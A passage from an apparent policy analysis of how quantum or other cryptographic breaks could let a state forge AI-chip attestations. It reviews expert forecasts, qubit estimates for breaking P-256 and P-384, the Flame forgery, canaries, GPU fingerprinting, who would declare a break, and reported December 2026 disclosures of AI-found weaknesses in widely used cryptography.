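It is hard to tell how many experts changed their minds. In 2024, 10 of the 32 experts put the ten-year chance at about 50% or more, and in the next edition 13 of 26 did. If six experts who gave lower odds had dropped out, the share would have risen from 31% to 38% without anyone changing an answer. Estimates have also fallen before. Respondents to the 2019 to 2021 surveys gave higher odds of a code-breaking machine by the mid-2030s than respondents to the latest one did, and Mosca and Piani attribute the dip that followed those surveys to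 tighter funding and paused research after the pandemic.

### Problems with using the survey for chips

Ivezic first criticizes the small sample, which shrank from 37 people in 2023 to 26. In a sample that size, one expert moving from "under 30%" to "about 50%" raises the high average by 1.5 percentage points.

He also objects to the choice of experts. Twelve work in Europe, nine in North America, three in Asia and two in Oceania, and none is based in China. Few come from national laboratories or from the companies building error-corrected machines. This matters for export controls aimed at China, because the group leaves out people who might know the most about the likeliest forger. Most of the experts who answered a question about covert research thought such research could shift the timeline by two years or more.

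The survey also covers only RSA-2048, whereas AI chips sign with elliptic curves. *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms (2020)* estimated that breaking a 256-bit curve takes 2,124 logical qubits, compared with 9,287 for RSA-3072, which is about as hard to break on an ordinary computer. Newer methods have narrowed the difference in qubits, but breaking elliptic curves still takes far fewer operations.

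The survey's 24-hour limit makes the mismatch worse. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates what both attacks would require on a machine built from cat qubits, which are superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. A machine with about 22,600 cat qubits would factor RSA-2048 in just over three days, too slow to count in the survey, while one with about 29,600 would break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in an hour. Someone could therefore forge attestations with a machine that doesn't meet the survey's definition of a code-breaking quantum computer.

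Finally, the experts could not take into account several important results that appeared after the survey closed, either before or soon after its publication. Ivezic lists Google's estimates for elliptic curves, a design that would factor RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, and a proposal for neutral-atom machines. All of them lowered the size of machine that seems necessary for an attack.

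Most of these problems suggest that forgery could come earlier than the survey implies. But most of the experts work on quantum computers and may be too hopeful about their own field, so their estimates may be too early. One of them wrote in 2024 that the chance of breaking RSA within ten years was near zero, but that progress might speed up suddenly. Both sides of the argument about method also have commercial interests. Mosca and Piani's company sells help with the move to post-quantum cryptography, while Ivezic runs a consultancy and promotes his own method of tracking progress.

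### How big a machine the attack needs

An attack on an elliptic-curve key consists mostly of repeatedly adding points on the curve while the computer keeps its quantum state intact. The difficulty of running it depends on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, call the product of these two numbers the volume of a run. Any logical qubit can fail at any step, so the error rate per qubit per gate has to be well below one divided by the volume. Babbush and colleagues' estimate of 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates gives a volume of about 10¹¹, so the error rate would have to be well below one in a hundred billion.

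Designers can often save qubits by using more gates. One recent design needs only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, and would be very slow. A 2023 design by Daniel Litinski uses far fewer gates but more than twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues compare their own circuits with both designs.

Others soon matched the circuits that Google's team withheld. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published in June, gives a design with about 1.5% more qubits and somewhat fewer gates than Google's. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open contest to shrink the circuit for adding two elliptic-curve points. According to Guang and colleagues, entrants reduced the circuit's qubit count multiplied by its gate count by 86%. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a computer-checked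 version of a 2017 estimate for P-256.

| Design for a 256-bit key | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 design that Zhang and colleagues checked, for P-256 | 2,330 | 126 billion |
| Litinski, 2023 | over 2,200 | about 200 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, Bitcoin's curve | 1,200 or 1,450 | 90 or 70 million |
| Schrottenloher, Bitcoin's curve | 1,208 or 1,462 | 73 or 58 million |
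| Schrottenloher, any 256-bit curve | 1,208 or 1,462 | 106 or 84 million |
| Baseline design in Guang and colleagues, Bitcoin's curve | 1,457 | 39 million |
| Guang and colleagues, Bitcoin's curve, each of 102 runs | 1,246 | 12 million |

The attack in the last row replaces one long run with 102 short ones. Each reveals a little about the key, and an ordinary computer combines the results. The total work is much greater, but the volume of the largest run is smaller than in the baseline design by a factor of almost four, so the attack can work on a machine with a higher error rate. Guang and colleagues proved that, for the usual kind of run and within their limit on total work, splitting alone shrinks the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86. The rest of the reduction comes from more efficient arithmetic, some of which uses symmetries that Bitcoin's curve has and P-256 lacks.

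Babbush and colleagues assume that each Toffoli gate takes about 15 microseconds on a superconducting machine, so 70 million gates take 18 minutes and 90 million take 23. At that speed, each of the 102 short runs would take three minutes and the whole attack about five hours. On a machine a thousand times slower, a short run would take about two days and the attack seven months. A forger who wants a root key could wait that long, or split the runs among several machines.

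The number of *physical* qubits varies much more, because it depends on what the hardware can do. Babbush and colleagues estimated just under half a million, assuming that about one in a thousand physical operations fails and that each qubit connects only to its four neighbours. Google has already demonstrated such hardware on a small scale. Litinski estimated about nine million for a machine that computes with light.

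Lower figures depend on hardware that nobody has yet built. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for Alice & Bob, a French company developing cat qubits, estimate that breaking an elliptic-curve key would take 29,600 qubits. An earlier cat-qubit design needed 126,133 qubits and nine hours. Pappalardo and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound because they reused parts from their RSA design. But they assume that one type of error, the bit flip, practically never happens, with about 100 years between flips for the RSA attack. Even the much smaller test problem they propose would require about two months between flips, far longer than anyone has measured. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a lower figure for a different kind of qubit. A regime that used either figure as the size of machine to watch for would be relying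 on one kind of hardware.

### P-256 and P-384

Most of these estimates are for Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, rather than the curves in AI chips. Arithmetic on secp256k1 takes unusually little computation because its prime is very close to a power of two. Schrottenloher's circuit for any 256-bit prime needs as many qubits as the secp256k1 version but nearly 50% more gates, and would take 21 to 27 minutes at Google's assumed speed. P-256's prime also has a special form, so a circuit designed for it might need fewer gates. Either way, P-256 offers almost no more protection than Bitcoin's curve.

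Schrottenloher's general circuit has a volume about 2,300 times smaller than the 2017 design for P-256. The reduction comes entirely from better algorithms, since neither circuit's volume depends on the hardware.

*Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking P-384 takes 1,973 logical qubits, down from 3,151 and 3,492 in earlier work. The design saves qubits but needs many more gates than Google's. Extrapolating from Google's 4.5 qubits per bit of key gives roughly 1,730 qubits for a 384-bit key. Scaling the gates by the cube of the key length, as before, gives about 3.4 times as many for P-384 as for P-256, or 280 to 360 million based on Schrottenloher's figures. This gate count, also an extrapolation, implies a run of 70 to 90 minutes on a fast machine.

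Breaking P-384 takes 2⁶⁴ times as many steps as breaking P-256 on an ordinary computer, but only about one and a half times as many logical qubits on a quantum computer. If the size of the best quantum computers doubles every one to two and a half years, P-384 could be broken about 7 to 18 months after P-256, plus whatever time engineers need to reduce errors enough for the longer run. A regime could reasonably trust chips with P-384 keys slightly longer, but it would have little reason to treat them as a separate problem.

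### The machines that exist

Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, listed the best hardware as of June 2026. IBM had built a chip with 1,121 physical qubits, and Atom Computing an array of 1,180 atoms. Quantinuum had reached 48 logical qubits, and a group from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra up to 96.

The largest of these machines has about 400 times fewer physical qubits than Google's estimate requires. The gap in logical qubits is much smaller, since 96 is about a twelfth of 1,200, but this count doesn't measure how long the qubits last. An attack has to keep more than a thousand of them working through tens of millions of gates. Google's Willow chip used its 105 qubits to make a single logical qubit that survived more than twice as long as the chip's best physical qubit. This important result showed that error correction could help more than it hurt, but the attack needs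 logical qubits that are better by many orders of magnitude.

### Forecasts that disagree with the survey

Gershteyn and Alber put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. They reached these lower odds by giving equal weight to the expert surveys and their own simulation. In the simulation, the number of physical qubits in the best machine doubles every 1 to 2.5 years, and the number an attack needs halves every 4 to 20 years. Once a machine has enough qubits, its builders take another 2 to 12 years to make them work together reliably.

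The simulation centres on 2052 and the surveys on 2038 to 2040, so the combined forecast has two peaks. Its median, 2046, falls in the dip between them and is not especially likely under either method. Gershteyn and Alber therefore advise using the cumulative odds instead of the median.

They also show that the chance of a code-breaking machine by 2035 is about 8% if the surveys get a quarter of the weight, and 24% if they get three quarters. The chance rises in proportion to the surveys' weight, so the simulation alone must give a chance close to zero. The one-in-six figure is therefore roughly half the surveys' one-in-three chance, and its reliability depends on how strong the case is for ruling out a machine by 2035.

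That case looks overstated. Estimates of the physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025, halving about every 17 months. The estimate for elliptic curves fell faster, from Litinski's nine million to Google's half million in three years. The simulation's fastest setting, one halving every four years, is much slower than either. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against a machine in the early 2030s, though a date after 2040 is quite possible, because the decline can't continue forever and the allowance for engineering delays is sensible.

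Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, who designed the ladder of small keys, are at the other extreme. Their scenarios put the first break of a 256-bit key between 2027 and 2033, provided that error rates, error-correcting codes and the supply of resource-intensive gates improve as they assume. They give no probability that these assumptions will hold, so their window is not comparable with a survey average. Project Eleven (2026) published a baseline of 2033, with an optimistic date of 2030 and a pessimistic one of 2042. This baseline is also a scenario with no stated probability, and the company profits if people migrate early.

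### From probabilities to years

To choose a date, a regime needs to know when the chance of a break passes a given level. If the chance is p₁ after t₁ years and p₂ after t₂ years, a straight line between them reaches an intermediate chance q after

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (q − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁).

The survey's low average is 28% for ten years and 51% for fifteen, and its high average is 49% and 70%. The line also needs a value for five years. In 2024, the experts' answers gave five-year averages of about 5% and 14%, which were a little over a quarter and about two fifths of that year's ten-year averages. Assuming the same proportions still hold, the five-year chances are now about 8% and 20%. This assumption affects only the earlier dates.

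Counting from March 2026, linear interpolation puts the low average at 20% after 5 + 5 × (20 − 8) / (28 − 8) = 8 years, in early 2034, and at 50% after 10 + 5 × (50 − 28) / (51 − 28) ≈ 14.8 years, in late 2040. The other survey dates are calculated the same way, with the probability starting at zero in 2026. The dates in the last column come from applying this method to Gershteyn and Alber's forecast, except for the 10% date, which is the lower end of their 80% range.

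| Chance of a break | Survey, high average | Survey, low average | Gershteyn and Alber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | late 2028 | late 2031 | about 2032 |
| 20% | early 2031 | early 2034 | about 2036 |
| 50% | mid-2036 | late 2040 | about 2046 |

The dates in the first row are the least reliable. If the five-year averages had stayed at their 2024 levels, the high average would reach 10% in late 2029 instead of late 2028. With a straight line from zero to the ten-year value, the low average would reach 10% two years earlier, in late 2029. The high average also depends heavily on how wide the answer ranges were. Almost six of the 14 percentage points in the 2024 five-year figure came from six experts who answered "under 30%" and were therefore counted as 30%.

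On these curves, the chance of a break by January 2032, when the early attack in the example occurs, is between 11% and 25%. By January 2039, when the late attack occurs, it is between 41% and 61%. The chance of a break by the example's distrust date of January 2031 is about 8% to 19%. Without a distrust date, the last old-style chip would stay in service until January 2036, when the chance would be 27% to 48%. All these figures are for breaking RSA-2048 within a day. The chances are probably higher for a forger who needs only one P-256 root key and can spend weeks on it.

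## Whether anyone would notice a secret break

The probabilities above concern when someone builds a code-breaking quantum computer. A capability trigger takes effect only when people outside the programme find out, which could be years later if the builder keeps quiet.

Mosca and Piani also asked their experts how much covert research by state laboratories, secretive companies or criminals could shift the timeline. Most of the 22 who answered thought the shift could be two or more years, and six (27%) said more than three. Mosca and Piani advise readers to assume that the threat is closer than open publications suggest.

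If secret programmes are two years ahead of the survey's curves, the chance that someone can forge signatures by the example's distrust date of January 2031 is about 15% to 31%, instead of 8% to 19%. Part of that increase may be double counting, because the survey's main question was how likely *anyone* is to build the machine, and experts who believe in secret programmes may already have allowed for them.

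Babbush and colleagues expect outsiders to know less as quantum computers improve, because companies will publish less once they have something to sell and "late-joiners" may attempt a quick breakout, perhaps with stolen designs. They think the first code-breaking machines might be "detected on the blockchain rather than announced". Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone can see an old coin move. Chips send their attestations to a verifier, so outsiders have no similar public record to search.

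### Signs of a secret programme

In *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*, RAND Corporation physicist Parker (2023) argued that a secret quantum computer that can break encryption is extremely unlikely. Parker's first example was a leak in 2019, when a NASA employee mistakenly posted a draft of a paper that Google was keeping quiet about. The paper described the first quantum computer to beat a supercomputer at a mathematical problem. The employee removed the draft within hours, but most experts had read it by the time Google published.

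Parker argues on economic grounds that a secret programme would have to stay ahead of a rich and competitive industry. Some commercial uses should also need smaller machines than code-breaking. By one estimate, simulating a carbon-capture catalyst takes 20% as many qubits. Companies would therefore probably announce useful machines first, and even a government would give up billions of dollars by keeping its machine for spying.

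Governments have given up that kind of money before. Ivezic (2026) recalls in *The Coming CRQC Blackout* that in 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised what became RSA. The agency kept it classified until December 1997, while others reinvented it and built the modern internet on it. IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request until outsiders rediscovered it in the late 1980s. Ideas are much easier to hide than a large machine, but these cases show that an agency may value secrecy above profit and that a company may stay silent when its government asks.

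The machine has also become easier to hide. Parker estimated it might draw 125 megawatts, a significant fraction of a coal-fired power station's output. At the time, the best-known design for breaking RSA-2048 needed 20 million physical qubits. If power use falls in proportion to the number of qubits, Google's half-million-qubit machine would draw about 3 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site could supply. Caltech, whose researchers helped develop the neutral-atom design, says useful machines might need as few as 10,000 qubits.

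Buying the parts could still give a programme away, but the parts depend on the type of machine. *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (Vidal Bustamante and Burke, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, traces the supply chains. Superconducting machines need dilution refrigerators, which few companies make, and helium-3, a scarce gas that governments regulate tightly. An intelligence agency that tracked both would have a fair chance of noticing a very large superconducting machine, but could miss one made of neutral atoms, which relies on precise lasers and optics. Those also have few suppliers, but remote sensing and directed-energy weapons use similar equipment, so an order for them is weak evidence of a quantum computer. A country may also make its own parts, which never pass through customs. *China's Quantum Supply Chain* is about how export controls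 "are building what they sought to prevent", as its subtitle puts it.

Hiring is another clue. The leading experts know each other, so Parker expects colleagues would notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing, as happened during the Manhattan Project. Parker concedes that this clue will become less reliable as the industry grows and more of its work becomes proprietary.

A lack of papers is harder to interpret, because a laboratory may have found nothing or may be barred from publishing. Google's team briefed the US government before releasing its estimates for elliptic curves, and Ivezic expects such voluntary briefings to give way to government orders. Some researchers favor disclosure. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson says the cryptographer Nadia Heninger persuaded him that people who find attacks needing fewer resources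 should generally disclose them, after a delay if necessary. Google withheld its circuits, but Schrottenloher matched them after only 63 days. Ivezic, however, thinks government lawyers will conclude from this that a laboratory with a secret result should not even announce that it has one.

Even a well-informed agency would probably learn more about the size of a programme than about its success. Refrigerators, lasers and buildings leave traces, but faster error correction or a better-compiled attack program could make a failing machine work without leaving any. For this reason, Oratomic, the company behind the 10,000-qubit design, warned that progress "may not be externally visible". A state with a large, openly acknowledged programme has further cover, because it can explain almost any purchase. Some analysts believe that Chinese publications trail actual capability by 18 to 24 months,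 but Ivezic could not verify the figure.

Ivezic also suggests watching what well-informed governments do. In 2015 the NSA began moving away from elliptic curves, years before the replacement standards existed. That was useful advice to start migrating, but it would have been a poor trigger for ending trust in attestations, because eleven years later nobody has publicly broken a full-size key with a quantum computer.

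### Flame

In a well-documented case, the attackers behind the Flame spyware forged signatures with an unpublished method. Fillinger and Stevens (2015) worked out how they did it in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*.

The forgers exploited MD5, a function that reduces a document of any length to a 128-bit hash. The signer signs the hash, so if two documents have the same hash, which is called a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. In the first public collisions, the two documents could differ only in a short, random-looking stretch, which was of little use to a forger. With a later method, the chosen-prefix collision, an attacker chooses two different documents and adds a short block to each so that the hashes match.

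| Date | Public results and responses | Flame |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Wang and colleagues present the first MD5 collisions | |
| 2007 | Stevens and colleagues publish the first chosen-prefix collision | A file that may belong to an early version appears |
| December 2008 | Researchers demonstrate a forged certificate that lets them pose as a certificate authority | |
| 2009 | They publish the details, and tools become available; Microsoft bars MD5 from its root certificate programme | |
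| 2010 | | In use by this year at the latest |
| May 2012 | | Iran's computer emergency team, Kaspersky Lab and CrySyS Lab find it |
| June 2012 | Microsoft reports that an older algorithm let attackers sign code in its name | |

The 2008 demonstration needed a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, according to Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says*. Microsoft had been replacing MD5 since at least that year, but it overlooked a licensing service that still issued MD5 signatures. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same hash, one that looked harmless and one that let its holder sign code as Microsoft. They got the service to sign the first, and the signature was also valid for the second. Flame could then intercept a computer's request to Windows Update and send back a copy of itself that looked like a genuine update.

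Malware experts were nearly certain that one or more states had developed Flame. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, attributed it to the United States and Israel. The attackers chose their targets carefully, which helped them avoid discovery for at least two years, and perhaps five if the 2007 file was theirs. Neither estimate shows when they added the forged certificate.

Stevens at first assumed that the attackers had used his published method. Then he examined the certificate with a new forensic tool and found an unknown variant, whose design, he told the Dutch research institute CWI, "required world-class cryptanalysis". From a later reconstruction, Fillinger and Stevens estimated that each collision took about 2^49.3 MD5 steps, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. That is about 27 times as much computation as the 2^44.55 steps needed by the published method. The attackers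 also needed many attempts, and the slides *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* estimate that the forgery was 10 to 100 times as difficult as the 2008 attack. Even so, 560 cores could have produced a collision every three days, which is within reach of a university group.

Flame is weaker evidence against capability triggers than it first appears, because it mainly shows the danger of failing to fully withdraw trust from a broken algorithm. A trigger tied to public MD5 results would have fired in 2004, or in December 2008 at the latest, before the first confirmed use of Flame. Microsoft had that warning, but its software kept accepting old MD5 signatures and one of its services kept making new ones.

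It does suggest that a forger can operate for years while every signature passes verification. Investigators found the malware first and explained the signature afterwards. They could explain it because a collision leaves a recognisable pattern in a certificate, even when the other certificate in the colliding pair is missing. Someone forging elliptic-curve signatures would leave no such pattern and would need only the maker's public key, so they would not have to trick the maker into signing anything.

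### What an untouched canary shows

A canary, a public key with a bounty for whoever breaks it, reveals a secret break only if whoever broke the key claims the bounty. According to openparliament.ca, a member of a Canadian parliamentary committee asked whether anyone would know when a quantum computer started attacking, and a witness replied that one might not notice. The witness recalled how carefully the Allies hid that they had broken Enigma, the German cipher machine. A 2020 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, made a similar comparison with the Allies and warned that adversaries may not disclose such a capability.

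Claiming the bounty would destroy most of what the secret is worth. Suppose it is worth v dollars a year to its holder, who expects to have it to themselves for another T years. A bounty of B dollars is tempting only if

B > v × T.

If the secret is worth $100 million a year and is expected to last three years, the bounty has to exceed $300 million. A state could require much more, because the same machine can attack other elliptic-curve keys, including those that protect a rival's communications. The bounty would then have to exceed the value of that intelligence as well as the value of forged attestations. A bounty works best when the secret is about to come out anyway, because a holder who expects a competitor to announce a break next month has much less to lose by claiming it.

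Now suppose a regime thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has already broken the keys in secret, and a 20% chance that such a person would have claimed the canary. If nobody has claimed it, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance of a secret break as

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 8.2%.

Out of 100 equally likely situations, someone has broken the keys in ten. In two of those ten, whoever broke them claims the bounty, and the regime finds out. The regime can't tell the other eight from the 90 in which nobody has broken the keys.

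| Chance that a holder would claim | Secret break still possible, starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 28.9% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

To lower a 10% suspicion to 1%, the regime would have to believe that about 91% of holders would claim the canary. That might be true of companies, but the regime is mostly worried about states. If the two situations with a claim both involve companies and the other eight involve intelligence agencies, the untouched canary rules out only the companies, which were never going to forge anything.

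More years without a reported break aren't necessarily stronger evidence that no secret break exists. They would be if anyone with a secret break decided afresh each year whether to reveal it, but an agency that keeps the secret this year will probably keep it next year for the same reasons. Meanwhile, quantum hardware improves, so the chance of a secret break may be growing faster than continued silence reduces it.

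### Catching forged attestations in use

The witness before the Canadian committee also said one warning sign would be software that carries a company's official signature but never came from the company. A chip regime could similarly look for cases where a valid attestation contradicts other evidence. The published work on checking chips by other means assumes that a thief has extracted the key from the hardware, so what follows about quantum forgers is inference.

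Forgeries of chips that don't exist are the easiest to catch, because the verifier can check each claimed chip against the maker's production records. Those records would need protection other than an elliptic-curve signature. An alarm that goes off when one identity reports from two places at once would catch a careless forger who copied the identity of someone else's working chip.

A state that wants to hide its own chips can avoid both mistakes. Suppose it has declared 1,000 chips at a known site. It computes their private keys, moves the chips to a secret site, and leaves an ordinary computer at the declared site to sign attestations with those keys. Each identity is genuine and appears at only one site, as long as the real chips send no attestations.

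Response times alone don't expose this decoy. In the method that Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, describe, a server sends a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the device that answers can be no farther away than

d = c × (t − t₀) / 2,

where c is the speed of light, t the total time and t₀ the time the device spends computing. If the answer takes 4 milliseconds and computing takes 1, the device is within 450 kilometres. An answer that arrives too late contradicts the declared location. But the decoy is at the declared location and has the right key, so its answers arrive on time.

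Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead of its key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used such differences to tell apart graphics processors that earlier browser-tracking methods could not distinguish. Shor's algorithm would not obviously help a forger copy these differences.

The new test makes a GPU's many processing units race each other. In each round, one thread on every unit tries to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The values the threads read show the order in which they reached the counter, and that order varies from chip to chip. A number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. The regime would record a chip's fingerprints for many seeds before it is sold. Later, it would send one of those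 seeds that it had not yet used and compare the answer with the recorded fingerprint, so a decoy could not simply replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, rented through a cloud service. They ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They picked the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs (95% confidence interval, 98.5% to 100%).

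This is a promising result from a very small test. An error rate of 1.5%, which is within the interval, would mean 1,500 mistakes in a single round of checks on 100,000 chips. Tee and Happel's task also differs slightly from a verifier's, because they looked for the closest match among 24 chips, whereas a verifier has to decide whether an answer is close enough to the record of one particular chip. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel or run at different temperatures, or that an attacker cannot simulate a chip well enough to fool the test.

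The fingerprint also takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, which makes it hard to combine with a location check. The decoy could pass the challenge to the real chip at the secret site and relay the answer. To notice the delay, the verifier must know the computing time very precisely. If the state made the computation 1% faster, for instance by overclocking the chip, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel more than 4,000 kilometres each way at the speed of light.

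Registration looks more manageable. Checking a chip every week for six years would use 312 seeds. Measuring the chip beforehand, with eight runs per seed, would take about two hours. Chips already in service would need to be measured the same way during an inspection, preferably before anyone could forge their attestations. Otherwise the regime might register a substitute under a missing chip's name.

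Even a perfect fingerprint would not reveal a forged report about a chip's firmware. An attestation also reports the firmware's state, and an owner who knows the device key could sign a false report while the chip's location and fingerprint are both correct. Detecting this would require an independent examination of the firmware or some other evidence of what the chip is doing.

Random inspections can catch the missing chips without any new technology. If 1% of the declared chips are absent and inspectors visit 300 chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

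1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If a chip went missing and its attestations still verified, that would show that someone else can use its key, but not how they got it. If this happened to chips from several makers that shared no suppliers or key storage, ordinary theft would be a less likely explanation and a break of the underlying mathematics a more likely one.

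## Who would declare a break, and on what evidence

If inspectors found several chips missing despite valid attestations, they would have good reason to suspect that someone had broken the keys. Somebody would then have to decide whether to stop trusting every chip with that kind of key. Few people have written about who should decide this for AI chips, so we can only infer how export regulators or treaty parties would act from their interests.

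### Export regulators and treaty parties

A national export regulator can act alone. If its licences require chips to attest to their identity and firmware, it can choose which signatures to accept, and it has to convince only its own government and perhaps a court. It can therefore rely on evidence it could never publish, such as an intercepted message or a confidential briefing from a company.

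The regulator still depends on whoever holds that evidence. An intelligence agency that discovers a weakness in P-256 may want to exploit it, and so have a reason not to tell its own country's regulator. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose the security flaws it finds, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Soghoian cites Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that became public in 2014. Two anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years, which the NSA denied.

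Acting on secret evidence can also reveal some of it. If a regulator stopped accepting P-256 signatures but still accepted P-384, everyone would learn roughly where the weakness was. To hide that, the regulator would have to reject both, including P-384 attestations that were still sound.

Treaty parties need evidence that their rivals will accept. Suppose the United States tells China that P-256 is broken but refuses to explain how. Chinese officials have to ask how likely the Americans would be to announce this if it were true, and how likely if it were false. In terms of odds,

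odds after the announcement = odds before × P(announcement | break) / P(announcement | no break).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that American and Chinese officials both start with a 10% estimate that a break has happened, which is odds of 1 to 9. An American regulator might believe that a US intelligence agency would announce a break 90% of the time if there was one and 2% of the time if there wasn't. An announcement would then multiply the regulator's odds by 45 and raise the estimate to 83%. Chinese officials might put the same two figures at 60% and 20%, because they suspect a ruse. The announcement would only triple their odds, raising their estimate to 25%. A statement that is enough for a regulator may therefore be nearly useless under a treaty.

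### Reasons to hide a break and reasons to invent one

A state that can forge attestations gains by keeping quiet, because it can hide chips for as long as its rival trusts the signatures. It has less reason to keep quiet if it believes its rival has found the same weakness, because each side could then deceive the other. The side with more to fear from hidden chips might then prefer that both stop relying on the old attestations.

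A state gains from a false alarm when its rival relies more on the old attestations. Suppose state A has put post-quantum keys in 90% of its chips and state B in 30%. If the treaty stops accepting elliptic-curve signatures, A loses the attestations of 10% of its chips and B loses those of 70%. B must then admit inspectors to many more sites or switch the chips off. If both states had replaced half their chips, a false alarm would hurt A as much as B.

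If any party can declare a break by itself, a false declaration can succeed, but if every party must agree, a state that is secretly forging attestations can block the decision. One solution is to treat an announcement as grounds for a test that nobody can fake, and to let the result settle the matter without a vote.

### The disclosures of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased AI models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and are not an immediate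 threat to the public.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It gave special attention to hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys on which the rest of a device's security depends, because owners may be unable to update them after purchase. An AI chip's device key presents this problem. The NSA also told organisations to plan to replace equipment where necessary. In a second statement, with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it said that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed faster migration the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

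*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the threat from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He would not say which ones, or whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected it to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. That is more reassuring for bank customers than for a chip regime, where the most likely forger is a state.

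The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office shared the NSA's assessment. The NSA called for immediate acceleration, but Britain kept its existing timetable, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. NIST, by contrast, promised on 3 December to retire the vulnerable algorithms on a more aggressive timetable, Soghoian reports, less than two months after publishing its final timetable. An agency with access to secret findings can move a "fixed" date when it learns of a new attack, so its calendar already works partly as a capability trigger.

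People without access to the details had to guess, and an operator with thousands of P-256 chips could have found an expert to support almost any response. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 6 December, Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents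 no 'immediate threat'*, reported that neither the companies nor the government had said which standards were affected, or whether the standards' mathematical foundations were broken or only weakened.

### What the advisory implies for P-256 and P-384

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) made the most detailed attempt to work out the answer. He concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that P-384 and RSA might serve as a stopgap.

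Valsorda's main clue was a list of examples in the NSA's technical guidance, which tells operators to look for algorithms missing from the agency's approved lists. The examples include every elliptic curve except P-384 and the larger P-521, as well as pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about 256 bits. The list omits RSA, and the NSA accepted P-384 or 3072-bit RSA for new root keys. Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now permits combining old and new key-exchange methods, which it had previously discouraged, and he took this as a sign of haste.

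He thought the attack was probably classical, one that runs on ordinary computers. His reasons were that AI companies had found it and that a better quantum algorithm would not pose a significant threat without a leap in quantum hardware, which the agencies hadn't mentioned. The companies later described weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics", which fits this reading but could also refer to a shortcut for quantum computers.

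Hurst was less sure that the list revealed anything. The agency had recommended P-384 and long RSA keys in earlier guidance, so he would expect them in the new advisory whether or not anyone had discovered an attack. He suspected the agency was acting urgently instead because AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly its own systems change.

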